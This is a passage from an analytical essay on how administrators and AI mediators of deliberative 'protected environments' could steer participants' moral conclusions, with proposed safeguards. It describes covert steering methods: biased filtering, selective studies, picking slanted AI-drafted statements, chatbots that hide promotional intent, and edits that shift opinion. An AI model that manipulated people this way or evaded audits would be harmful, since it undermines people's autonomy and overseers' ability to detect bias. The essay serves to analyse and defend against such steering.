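In his reply, Christiano assumes that the filter serves the person it protects. If the administrator owns the filter and wants a particular conclusion, equal skill does not protect that person, because the party best able to recognise the manipulation is the one doing it.

The administrator can bias participants without writing anything. Suppose outsiders send equal numbers of honest arguments for and against eating animals, and the filter admits only 80% as many from one side as from the other. Participants then receive 56 arguments on one side for every 44 on the other, the same imbalance as in the biased interviews. Because each argument is honest, a participant who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong. The evidence of bias is in the rejected messages, which only the administrator has seen. This gives the administrator the same advantage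 that Christiano's attacker had with the discarded drafts.

Dai's worry about repair also becomes more serious, because a warning that the filter is biased must pass through the filter, and a model of what uncompromised people say could easily classify it as hostile. Restoring the balance that Christiano relies on requires someone with comparable skill and different interests to see what the filter rejects. Another option is to let participants run their own filters, though this has its own problems.

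### The case for withholding information

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1991 that withholding information from people can sometimes be justified for the sake of their own knowledge. He called this epistemic paternalism. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, sets out Goldman's main example, the American rules of evidence. Judges keep some kinds of evidence from jurors, such as hearsay or a defendant's past crimes, because jurors are likely to give it too much weight and reach the truth more often without it.

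This conflicts with the natural principle that anyone who controls the evidence should hand over everything relevant that is easy to provide. Goldman's answer was to judge such control by its results. As *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* summarises his account, a "communication controller" puts its own judgment in place of the audience's to improve what the audience believes, and this is good for knowledge when it leads to more true beliefs and fewer false ones. *Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media* extends this kind of defence to media shaped by algorithms, arguing that some paternalistic remedies are compatible with people's autonomy and even required by it. A protected environment would have a similar justification, because if a machine can write a false argument that almost nobody can resist, keeping it out may leave people better able to think.

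In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock challenges the justification by asking why better beliefs are valuable. If they are valuable because they improve people's lives, the administrator is practising ordinary paternalism and must answer the usual objections to running other adults' lives. If they are valuable simply as knowledge, it is hard to see why that would entitle anyone to interfere with a person who hasn't asked for help.

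This objection is weaker when people enter a protected environment freely, because they have asked for some filtering, much as someone might ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. But they have agreed to a general policy, and they can't assess individual decisions about messages they never see.

The greater difficulty is Goldman's requirement that the controller be an expert. Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* disputes that only experts can be entitled to interfere, but anyone who interferes needs a reliable way of knowing what misleads people. Courts can learn from verdicts that later turn out to be wrong, but moral reflection has no comparable record of known mistakes. The professional ethicists whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested were as easily swayed by the order in which cases were presented as anyone else. An administrator can often identify a false statement about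 how farms treat pigs, but has much less basis for calling an argument about the moral worth of pigs misleading, when that is what the participants are there to decide.

A courtroom also limits the judge in ways that a protected environment may not limit its administrator. Lawyers for both sides know what the judge has excluded, can argue about it while the jury is out of the room, and can appeal. If nobody can challenge an administrator's exclusions in these ways, Goldman's example does little to support them. The case for filtering is strongest for forged evidence, false factual claims, threats and floods of automated messages, and weakest for moral arguments, which a biased administrator would most want to filter.

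### From protection to indoctrination

Control over messages can also change how participants think about the outside world. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Lifton studied the Chinese Communist programme of "thought reform" in prisons and special universities. He identified eight features of such environments and offered them as criteria for judging any other environment. The most basic is milieu control, the control of human communication. It covers everything a person sees, hears, reads, writes and says, and eventually extends to their private thoughts.

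Lifton describes administrators so sure they had the truth that they considered it their duty to create an environment containing nothing else. They saw no need to hide their control. Participants might not know who was reporting what, but they knew the authorities were collecting extensive information about everyone.

Lifton thought that people need both outside information and inner reflection to test what their surroundings tell them. The damage comes from losing both, which puts a person under pressure to treat the approved ideology as real and everything else as unreal. Any thought that questions the environment's higher purpose is put down to a low or selfish motive. People also learn to blame their own impurities on outside influences, so denouncing the outside becomes a way to relieve guilt.

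A shelter against AI persuasion could gradually drift in this direction. The administrator begins by blocking plainly manipulative messages, then warns participants, correctly, that manipulation can feel like honest conviction. After that, participants who come to agree with outsiders look manipulated, and outsiders who object look like manipulators. Participants learn to distrust their own doubts, so the administrator no longer has to block much. Dai's filter, which treats an unexpected change of mind as a sign that the person has been compromised, would automate this process.

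The comparison is imperfect because thought reform also used imprisonment, forced confession and public humiliation, none of which a protected environment needs. Even with these methods, control was never complete. Lifton found that people exposed to thought reform responded with enthusiasm, passive compliance, withdrawal and resentment, sometimes in the same person. Isolation alone would probably control people less. But an AI administrator could monitor communication far more thoroughly, and for much longer, than any prison staff of the 1950s.

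Good intentions don't remove the problem. In *On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris uses "epistemic domination" for a relationship in which only one party can control the other's evidence. It exists even if the stronger party never uses the power, or uses it kindly, as parents often do. Harris also observes that heavy-handed restrictions make people suspicious and send them looking for other sources, so some authorities prefer inconvenience and distraction to outright bans. An administrator might therefore block very little and instead make unwelcome arguments slow to arrive and tedious to read.

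### Published rules, appeals and exits

Publishing the filter's rules is the easiest check to introduce, but it is weak on its own. Everyone can agree with a rule against messages that "bypass people's reason", but its effect depends on how the administrator applies it. Detailed rules are more informative, but attackers can also use them to learn what to avoid. Outsiders learn more by testing the filter. They can write pairs of messages that match in length, tone and quality but argue for opposite conclusions, then compare how many of each get through. About 390 messages on each side would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a filter that admits 50% of one kind and 40% of the other, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. The test works only if the filter can't recognise the test messages, and it should measure delays as well as rejections.

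Appeals to outsiders deal with individual decisions. A participant can't appeal against the loss of a message she has never heard of, so the administrator would have to tell senders when it rejects something and give participants a list of what it has withheld, with a neutral description of each item. The outside body could use the standard from the jury cases and reverse any exclusion, of a person or a moral argument, if there is a reasonable possibility that the administrator objected to the conclusion. This standard would let in some manipulation, which is acceptable for moral arguments but probably not for forged evidence or threats.

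A private channel for messages to outsiders is harder to object to. Filtering is meant to keep manipulation from coming in, which gives the administrator no reason to read what participants send. Such a channel lets them report a biased moderator or a colleague's expulsion without the administrator knowing who complained. It would also remove the knowledge, prominent in Lifton's account, that the authorities hear everything. But a participant could use the channel to sell a vote, so the voting system should give nobody a way to prove how they voted. Participants also can't learn whether anyone believed them through a channel that only carries messages out, so they need at least a short reply from a body that the administrator does not control.

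Lifton gives another reason to let participants talk privately with each other. He noticed that people drawn to ideas outside the official system often resisted those ideas as not fully legitimate until control loosened enough for them to share their thoughts with others. A doubter who learned that ten others had the same doubt would find it much easier to take seriously.

Freedom to leave protects participants, but it can also give the administrator a majority it didn't have. Suppose a group of 101 is split 55 to 46 against what the administrator wants. If ten of the 55 leave, the administrator's side wins by 46 to 45. An administrator could bring this about without expelling anyone, by making life unpleasant for its opponents. To prevent this, those who leave could keep their vote, or a lottery could replace them with people who hold similar views. An outside body should also ask them why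 they left. Most of those who withdrew from the Irish assembly had personal reasons, such as illness or a new job, so a few departures prove little, but a series of departures from one side would be a warning sign.

The right to leave also means little if there is nowhere tolerable to go. If the world outside is full of machine persuasion, participants may stay with an administrator they distrust, and the administrator benefits from making the outside sound worse than it is. A rival environment would give them another option. Short visits outside, with a right to return, would at least let participants check the administrator's description, though some would bring back whatever the protected environment was meant to keep out.

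## Supplying the information, the wording and the moderators

An administrator with framing control may not need a biased filter that rejects what other people send, because it also commissions the studies, writes the briefing and hires the moderators. Its choice of studies alone can change a decision, even if nobody lies and the participants reason perfectly.

### Choosing what to find out

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially puts the chance of guilt at 30%, and she convicts if she comes to think guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to question and which tests to order, but he must report the results honestly.

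The judge would always acquit without an investigation, and would convict 30% of the time if the investigation were perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Out of every 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so an incriminating result raises her estimate of guilt to 50%, and she convicts. As a result, she convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those she convicts are innocent.

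She makes no error in this. She knows what the prosecutor wants and how he designed the investigation, and on average her belief doesn't move: she ends at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40, which averages 30%. The prosecutor has only rearranged her uncertainty, so that acquittals come with complete certainty and convictions with the bare minimum. In this example,

highest chance of conviction = starting belief ÷ belief needed to convict = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

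Suppose participants put the chance that fish suffer at 30%, and would stop fishing if it reached 50%. An administrator can get them to stop 60% of the time by commissioning the blurred kind of study, or ensure that they keep fishing by commissioning nothing, so the administrator's steering power is 0.60.

A stricter standard helps against the administrator who wants participants to give up fishing. If they required 90% confidence before doing so, blurred studies could persuade them at most 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 33%, of the time, barely more than honest research would. But the administrator who wants no change can still succeed by doing nothing. Criminal courts accept this imbalance because they think convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. Participants in a moral reflection may not agree on which mistake is worse.

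Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on several assumptions. The prosecutor commits to an investigation before he knows what it will show, and he can't hide the result. A real administrator might commission five studies and circulate one, which could mislead participants much more if they never learn of the other four. The judge also has no other source of information. A rival who could order further tests would limit how far the prosecutor could sway her. Finally, the prosecutor knows exactly how much evidence she needs to convict.

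That last assumption is hard to satisfy for a group. The study that takes someone from 30% to 50% takes a person who started at 10% only to about 21%, which isn't enough to persuade them. One public briefing therefore works less well on people who start far apart. An AI assistant that briefs each participant privately could avoid this problem by choosing different tests for each person. In the model, it could persuade someone who started at 10% one time in five, and someone who started at 40% four times in five.

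The judge in the model also responds only to evidence, not to who presents it, their tone, or how often they nod.

### Moderators who take sides

Real people do seem to respond to such things. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) let 107 students in a Yale politics course vote on whether to write three short papers or one short paper and one long one. The vote was binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

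The students first talked in 24 small groups, each with a graduate student as moderator. Spada and Vreeland assigned the moderators' views at random. Partisan moderators read out three short arguments for their side during the 15-minute discussion, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. Neutral moderators expressed no opinion. The students then voted by secret ballot:

| Moderator's view of the long paper | Students | In favour before | In favour after |
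|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 34 | 4 | 1 |
| Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| For | 32 | 4 | 12 |

Support for the long paper was 17% with neutral moderators, 37.5% with moderators who favoured it and 3% with moderators who opposed it. A few scripted sentences and some body language produced the gap of about 34.6 points between the favourable and opposing moderators. The moderators felt paralysed by the script, and Spada and Vreeland suspect that moderators in real community meetings have more influence. Spada had watched some in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt, shout at and threaten participants.

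The sample was small, and 80% of the students preferred the short papers from the start, so moderators on that side had little room to add support. If each vote is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to 41 points for the 20.5-point rise, and from roughly 17 to 52 points for the full swing. The true uncertainty is greater, because students in the same group heard the same moderator and each other.

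A large swing in votes also does not always change the result. If every moderator had argued for the long paper and the students had voted independently at the observed rate, its chance of winning would have been under 1%, so the moderators' steering power over the class's decision was close to zero. If the same swing had been centred on 50%, with support at 33% or 67% depending on the moderator, their steering power would have been close to 1. An administrator's moderators therefore have the most influence on the result when participants are nearly evenly divided.

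Some of the influence may have been legitimate. The partisan moderators gave real reasons, such as the chance to use the short paper as a draft of the long one, and deliberation is supposed to let a student change her mind when she hears a good reason. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the moderator's endorsement. In either case, the administrator chose which reasons she heard from the moderator.

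A rule about speaking turns had almost as much effect as a partisan moderator. In some groups, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. In the first vote, the rule raised support for the unpopular long paper by about 17 points, whatever the moderator's view. It had no clear effect in a second vote, on exams, where the minority was even smaller. An administrator who knew which side was in the minority could choose such a rule for its effect and defend it as fair.

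### Why moderators mattered in São Tomé and not in Tanzania

The results of two larger studies seem to conflict on how much moderators matter. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) examined a national discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African state that expected oil revenue. The organisers selected moderators at random from a pool of civic leaders and officials. Differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers, and opinions moved towards the moderators' own preferences.

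The researchers recorded the moderators' preferences a week after the meetings, so the groups might have influenced the moderators instead. Spada and Vreeland think this unlikely, since the moderators would have had to be both very influential and very easily influenced. The third of the variation found between moderators may also reflect things other than steering. Some moderators may have run livelier meetings or noted down answers more loosely than others, even if none of them wanted a particular outcome.

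Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, found no such influence from facilitators' views in Tanzania. They invited roughly 380 randomly chosen citizens to Dar es Salaam for two days to discuss the country's newly discovered natural gas. The citizens met in groups of about fifteen, with randomly matched facilitators, and questioned panels of experts. When a facilitator favoured a policy by one unit more on the study's standardised scale, participants later favoured it by 0.023 units more (standard error 0.026), so an effect above about 0.07 is unlikely. Taking part itself reduced support for distributing gas money as cash by almost 0.3 standard deviations.

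Sandefur and colleagues also compared facilitators' prior views with written reports on the discussions. They say they found no relationship, but one of the coefficients is significantly negative (−0.349). Those reports leaned away from the facilitator's views, perhaps because someone tried too hard to be fair.

The findings most likely differ because the moderators behaved differently. The Tanzanian facilitators were told to encourage people to speak and never to express an opinion, while the partisan moderators at Yale were told to argue. The Tanzanian study therefore shows whether a trained facilitator's private views influence participants, and the Yale study shows what happens when a moderator uses the role to promote a view. Spada and Vreeland mention another experiment that fits this explanation, in which active and passive moderators who kept their views to themselves produced no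 reliable difference in participants' opinions.

Sandefur and colleagues also credit the secret questionnaires and the fact that participants didn't have to agree on an answer. In São Tomé, the groups gave collective answers, which lets a moderator influence the recorded answers as well as the people giving them. But secrecy can't explain the contrast with Yale, where the students also voted in secret. Timing might explain it, because the Yale students voted minutes after the moderator's last argument, whereas the Tanzanians answered by phone weeks later, when a brief influence could have faded. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

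Comparing facilitators also can't detect a slant that reaches every group. All the Tanzanian participants saw the same half-hour video and questioned the same experts. If these had favoured one policy, the bias would have looked like an effect of deliberation and wouldn't have differed between facilitators. It is somewhat reassuring that representatives of all three major parties, including two that supported some form of cash distribution, helped to approve the script, and that people who saw only the video didn't change their policy views. An administrator who wanted to steer people undetected would still do better to slant the shared briefing than to bribe individual moderators.

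### AI systems that write the group's statement

The same AI mediator can moderate every group. The best-known early system is the Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reported its results from 5,734 participants. Groups of up to five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without ever speaking to each other directly.

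Each person wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements (for example, 32), and another predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the leading statements. Participants ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, which the participants also ranked. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

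Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest, with a little over 56% preferring the AI's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The human mediators were people playing the role for the experiment. Groups were also less divided at the end than at the start.

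*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system treated minorities. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and an analysis found no statistical link between bias in the statements and changes in belief. These results are encouraging, but the system's operators wanted it to be fair, so they are little evidence of what an administrator with other aims could do.

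Such an administrator could start by choosing among the draft statements. The original system avoided exact duplicates but did nothing else to make its drafts diverse. Suppose 16 of 32 drafts are about equally acceptable to the group, and their lean on some moral question varies randomly, following a bell curve. Picking the one that most favours the administrator's view would move the statement about 1.8 standard deviations from the average draft. An administrator with the opposite aim could move it as far the other way, and the group would be about equally satisfied with either statement.

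It could also interfere with the predicted votes. Participants don't normally see the rankings the system attributes to them, so a model that misread one faction slightly more often than another would be hard to detect. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model can accidentally misread people who write in non-standard English more often than others. They suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

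An administrator can also steer the outcome through the rule for combining rankings. Tessler and colleagues call this rule a transparent lever, because changing it can give minorities more or less influence. Transparency helps only if the administrator publishes the rule and can't change it after reading the opinions. The philosophical objection is that any such rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus.

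Larger groups would make the drafts harder to check. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine the tables into ten clusters, and then combine the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at each stage, which is an advantage over a single summary. But if each of the three stages tilted the text by three points in the same direction, the final statement would be nine points off, and nobody would have seen a change of more than three points at any stage.

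Ordinary AI summaries can represent unusual opinions worse than common ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several models on sets of 300 opinions and found this bias in all of them. The gap was 34.4 times as large as the gap between randomly chosen groups, although this ratio is a better measure of how consistent the bias was than of how much meaning the summaries lost. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* adds that such summaries depend on the order of the opinions given to the model. An administrator could therefore try several orders and keep the summary it liked.

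### Influence that participants don't notice

AI facilitators can also influence a live discussion. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 people into groups of three to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. Each group talked for five minutes at a time, with or without an AI facilitator. The facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, though they didn't significantly increase agreement.

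That figure is the largest shift among several charities and comes from an exploratory analysis, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour any charity. An overseer should worry more that participants reported greater trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI influenced the outcome. They also said they liked the AI because it included everyone, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation.

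Several experiments have deliberately given assistants a slant. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used chatbots that argued for higher or lower defence spending without telling users about the slant. Users' opinions moved in the intended directions. Recognising the bias did little to protect them, though knowing more about AI helped modestly. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studied spoken conversations with slanted models, warns that users' satisfaction may hide the models' influence on them.

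The clearest figures on whether users detect bias come from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an assistant promoted sponsored products during a conversation. Only 22.3% of users noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when the assistant was told to conceal its intent. The researchers also scored how accurately users identified the promoted products, counting those who noticed nothing as zero. The average score was 9.5% with concealment, and only about 35% when users were explicitly warned and could see "Sponsored" labels.

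In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot shifted participants' moral judgments without seeming especially persuasive. This gives little support to the idea that people may be more alert when an assistant discusses their deepest convictions than when it helps them shop.

AI can also introduce a slant when it only edits what people write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from five families by asking them to improve or draft posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still pushed the texts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. This would matter in any environment where participants use AI to polish their contributions or explain other people's.

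Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled how such edits accumulate. In their model, people repeatedly update their opinions by combining their original view with the views they see others express, and the AI alters each expressed view on the way. It acts like an extra neighbour whom everybody hears and who never changes its mind. In the simplest case, where everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, the average opinion settles at

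final average = [s × starting average + (1 − s) × (1 − m) × v] ÷ [1 − m × (1 − s)]

Here s is the weight people keep on their original view, m is the share of each expressed view that survives editing, and v is the opinion the AI pulls towards. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 and gives their original view 20% of the weight, and the AI moves every message a tenth of the way towards 100. A message at 50 then arrives as 55, which few readers would notice, but the average opinion settles at about 64. Most of that shift happens within ten exchanges.

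The calculation assumes that readers never discover the editing and adjust for it, and that the AI pulls everyone in the same direction for as long as they talk. An administrator who supplies the only writing assistant in a closed environment could come close to meeting both conditions.

### Which checks survive testing

Having opposed sides write the briefing is a good defence against biased selection of evidence by the administrator, because each side has a reason to find studies that the other left out. Spada and Vreeland suggest that moderators with different views should likewise work together, and cite evidence that opposing messages can cancel out. But someone must still decide which sides to include. A briefing written jointly by farmers and animal welfare groups might never mention wild animals, because neither group cares much about them. The administrator could also appoint a weak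 advocate for the side it dislikes, so each side should choose its own authors. Letting the parties approve a finished text, as in Tanzania, is a weaker safeguard than letting them add to it, since they may not know what the drafters omitted.

Rotating moderators at random stops an administrator from sending its favourites to the groups that matter most, but it doesn't correct a biased pool. Random assignment would have produced about 31% support if 80% of the Yale moderators had favoured the long paper and 20% had opposed it, and about 10% if the proportions had been reversed. Whoever chose the pool could therefore still have shifted support by about 21 points, compared with 34.6 if they could choose every moderator, so the pool needs balancing too. Random assignment also makes the moderators' influence measurable. Rotation achieves nothing if all the moderators are copies of one AI model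 with the same instructions.

Using several models would probably remove only part of the bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families, possibly because the developers train them on overlapping text from the internet. Suppose each model has a bias of four points that it shares with the others and a separate bias of typically three points. Averaging nine models would cut the separate bias to about one point and leave the shared four points unchanged.

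Using several models helps more against deliberate steering. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Grok, the model behind X's "Explain this post" feature, backed the stance of posts opposing abortion more often than that of posts supporting abortion rights. They traced this to a single guideline X had given it. If an administrator slipped such a line into one system, that system would stand out from the others, provided that different people controlled their instructions. The comparison would not expose a company that had shaped the character of every model in use.

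Participants' approval of a summary is the weakest of these checks when used alone. Participants should keep the power to reject a summary, because they can catch one that plainly misreports them. But they can approve only what they see, and the groups studied by Parisi and colleagues trusted the process more when it was influencing them. It would be better to show participants several summaries from models given opposing instructions, and to let any minority attach an account in its own words.

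Warnings are easy to provide, and Spada and Vreeland recommend them, along with practice at resisting weak persuasive messages. But the shopping experiment suggests that people miss most of the promotion even with a prominent warning, and the defence-spending experiment suggests that spotting a bias doesn't remove its effect. Constant warnings could also teach participants to distrust arguments they ought to consider.

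AI mediation allows a test that human moderation does not. An outside inspector can give an AI mediator the same written opinions hundreds of times. The inspector could reverse or remove the administrator's instructions, or shuffle the opinions, and compare the resulting statements. This would directly measure the administrator's influence over the drafting. The inspector would need the exact system that participants use, with its full instructions, and the administrator would have to be unable to change it after the test.

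## Environments run by the state

A state can require an administrator by law to submit its AI mediator for inspection, and can punish the administrator for changing the system afterwards. Such powers are a large part of the case for letting the state run protected environments itself. Prosecutors can charge officials who break their legal duties, and voters can remove the ministers in charge. Most importantly, a court can void a tainted result even when the government likes it. A company can promise to obey an outside reviewer, but it can often withdraw the promise later.

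The first objection to the state running these environments is that it has an interest in what people conclude. A government that needs soldiers, taxes or farm exports already has views on war, property and animals, and the judges who would check it are officials of the same state. States have long run a similar environment for juries, shielding jurors from outside influence while they decide a serious question and assigning officials to look after them.

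### The deputies who looked after the jury

Wayne Turner stood trial in Tangipahoa Parish, Louisiana, for a murder committed during a robbery. The jury convicted him after three days, and the court sentenced him to death. State law required the jurors to stay together in an officer's charge, cut off from all outside communication. Sheriff's deputies drove them to restaurants and their lodgings, ate and chatted with them, and ran their errands. The judge told the jurors to get anything they needed through a deputy, who would also make their phone calls.

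Two of these deputies, Vincent Rispone and Hulon Simmons, were also the main prosecution witnesses. Rispone testified that Turner had led them to the spot in the woods where they found the murder weapon's cartridge clip. Simmons described how he had obtained a written confession. Turner did not testify before the jury, so his life depended largely on whether the jurors believed these two men. Simmons, who was in charge of the jury, said that he had eaten at least two meals at the jurors' table and had got to know one or two of them during the trial. He denied discussing the case.

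Turner's lawyer asked for a mistrial when each deputy testified. The judge refused because nobody had shown that either man had talked to the jurors about the case. He also didn't tell the deputies to keep away from the jury. Louisiana's highest court disapproved of the practice but upheld the conviction because nobody had shown any harm.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Turner v. Louisiana* (1965). The majority reasoned that three days of such close company with the deputies were bound to prejudice the jury, even if the deputies never mentioned the case. The deputies' position as the jurors' official guardians made this worse because it encouraged the jurors to trust them. Justice Clark, the only dissenter, also wanted the practice stopped, but he could not find a constitutional violation without proof of prejudice.

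Seclusion increased the deputies' influence because it removed almost everyone else the jurors might have talked to and made the jurors depend on the deputies for meals, transport and news from home. The deputies gained this influence in only three days, without needing to control the agenda or the evidence.

The natural rule is that nobody with a stake in the conclusion should look after the participants. A court can apply this rule to the people looking after a jury by checking the list of witnesses. The rule is harder to apply to moral reflection, because a cook or driver may care as much as anyone about whether the community should stop eating animals. A state could exclude people with an unusually strong interest, such as farmers and animal rights campaigners, and change the remaining staff often enough that participants don't rely on any one of them.

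### The clerk and the Murdaugh jury

An official can also try to influence jurors who are free to go home. Alex Murdaugh, a lawyer from a powerful South Carolina family, went on trial in early 2023 for murdering his wife and younger son, which he denies. The court kept the jurors only partly secluded during the six-week trial. According to Law&Crime's *Verdict watch begins in double murder trial* (2023), the judge told them not to look for media coverage of the case and to limit their other use of electronic devices. The court did not plan to sequester them even if deliberations ran for several days. They could still talk to people outside, and the Washington Examiner's *Alex Murdaugh trial* (2023) reported that the judge dismissed one juror after three witnesses said she had offered opinions on the evidence.

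Rebecca Hill, the elected clerk of court, looked after the jurors at the courthouse. Jurors later reported that Hill had urged them to watch Murdaugh closely when he testified, and not to let the defence fool or confuse them. She called the day of his testimony "epic". One juror said Hill told them, as deliberations began, that this shouldn't take long.

Hill was writing a book about the case. A clerk from another county testified that Hill had repeatedly said that a guilty verdict would sell more copies and that she hoped to buy a lake house. Hill denied making most of the remarks and denied wanting a conviction. She later pleaded guilty to perjury because she had denied letting journalists see sealed exhibits when she testified at the hearing on her conduct.

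Hill also got involved in a dispute over who sat on the jury. She drew the judge's attention to social media posts that she wrongly believed came from the ex-husband of the juror he later dismissed. That juror said Hill had asked her how she and the others were inclined to vote. The clerk's role therefore gave Hill some access control and framing control, though nobody had meant it to.

In May 2026, the South Carolina Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions in *The State v. Richard Alexander Murdaugh* (2026) and ordered a new trial. The court ruled against the state's own prosecutors in one of the most closely watched cases in the country, which is the strongest evidence here for trusting a state to correct itself. But the correction took more than three years. During the trial, neither the judge nor the lawyers on either side knew about the clerk's remarks, which came to light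 only months after the verdict, even though the jurors had been allowed to go home.

### Presuming that the contact did harm

The justices relied on a presumption of prejudice, under which courts assume that certain contacts with jurors were harmful unless the prosecution proves otherwise. The rule comes from *Remmer v. United States* (1954), a case about an attempt to bribe a juror. Under the version South Carolina adopted, the defendant must first present evidence that a third party's contact with a juror was more than innocuous. The court then presumes that the contact harmed the defendant, and the verdict stands only if the prosecution proves there is no reasonable possibility that the contact influenced it.

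The judge who first heard Murdaugh's request for a new trial had instead placed the burden on him. She accepted that Hill had made improper comments and found Hill's denials untrue, but ruled that Murdaugh had not shown any effect on the verdict. She said that at most three jurors had heard the comments and that the evidence was overwhelming. The South Carolina Supreme Court responded that a defendant is entitled to twelve impartial jurors, not nine or ten. It added that the trial judge's standard instructions could not have undone the effect of remarks he didn't know about.

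Some people think the justices went too far. *Alex Murdaugh's murder convictions overturned in South Carolina Supreme Court ruling* (Collins, 2026) reports that prosecutors had argued the clerk's comments were fleeting. A commentary in News From The States argues that Murdaugh's own testimony destroyed his credibility, and that nothing suggests the jury would have acquitted him if the clerk had behaved properly.

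This objection may well be right about the verdict. If the evidence alone would have led to a conviction 99 times in 100, the clerk's remarks could have raised the chance of conviction by at most one percentage point. A court applying the presumption might still void the result, because it does not ask how much the official changed the outcome. But nobody can rerun the trial without the remarks, so it seems fair that the side whose official caused the doubt should bear the uncertainty. The argument for putting this burden on the administrator is stronger in moral reflection, where steering is even harder to measure.

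Some contact between officials and participants is harmless, and a rule that voided every reflection in which a guard said good morning would be useless. South Carolina's courts had earlier let a verdict stand after a bailiff told a juror what the judge would probably do if the jury could not agree. Michigan sorts such contacts into three kinds, which Criminal Defense Newsletter's *Ask an appellate attorney* (2026) sets out. The last column of this table suggests a parallel for each:

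| Kind of contact | Example from a jury trial | What Michigan courts presume | Parallel in moral reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeping | Taking meal orders | No harm | Arranging rooms and travel |
| Administrative | Encouraging jurors to keep deliberating | Nothing either way | Asking a group to continue for another week |
| Substantive | Giving further instruction on the law | Harm | Saying which moral arguments are serious |

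The middle category would need stricter treatment in a protected environment than in court, because whoever chooses when to stop the reflection can steer its outcome. Courts can be lenient about encouraging a jury to continue because it usually needs a fixed level of agreement to reach a verdict, while a moral reflection may have no such rule.

### Why nobody may ask the jurors

The first judge asked the jurors whether the clerk had swayed them. One juror said that Hill's comments had influenced her verdict, then agreed that pressure from other jurors was the more accurate explanation. She later said that she had felt both influences. The other eleven said that Hill had not influenced them.

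The South Carolina Supreme Court held that the judge in Murdaugh's case should not have asked jurors how an outsider's remarks affected their thinking. Rule 606(b) of the state's rules of evidence lets jurors testify about what an outsider said to them, but not about its effect on them. The rule has a federal counterpart, and the reasons given for both are that lawsuits must end and that jurors need privacy to argue freely. A juror who expected lawyers to question her about every doubt might keep her doubts to herself. The justices also held that Murdaugh couldn't waive the rule, because it protects the jury system as a whole.

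Another reason applies to moral reflection, although the ruling doesn't rely on it. People often fail to notice what has influenced them, as the chatbot experiment by Teng and colleagues suggested. Participants' sincere denials that an administrator swayed them are therefore weak evidence that it didn't, and would be most misleading after skilful manipulation.

The rule also excludes testimony from someone who knows that she gave in to pressure. In Murdaugh's case, the presumption made up for this by removing the need to prove an effect. A state that adopted the rule without the presumption would mainly protect its own administrators, because participants would be unable to explain what had happened to them and critics would still have to prove harm.

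All this depends on somebody learning about the contact. Criminal Defense Newsletter describes how difficult that can be for lawyers with poor clients, since such conversations usually happen off the record and out of the defendant's sight. It advises lawyers to identify the jurors from the transcript, find their addresses and send each a postcard with two or three yes-or-no questions. One question might be whether the clerk or anyone else said anything about the case out of the judge's hearing.

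A state could routinely do the same for every participant, without waiting for a complaint. It would also have to decide who may bring a complaint. A criminal defendant has a lawyer and a strong motive to uncover misconduct, but a community reflecting on its values has no defendant. The groups that might lose most from a tainted conclusion, such as future generations or animals, can't hire investigators. Unless the state appoints an advocate with a duty to look for misconduct, its courts may never hear about it.

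### Could a moral reflection be run again?

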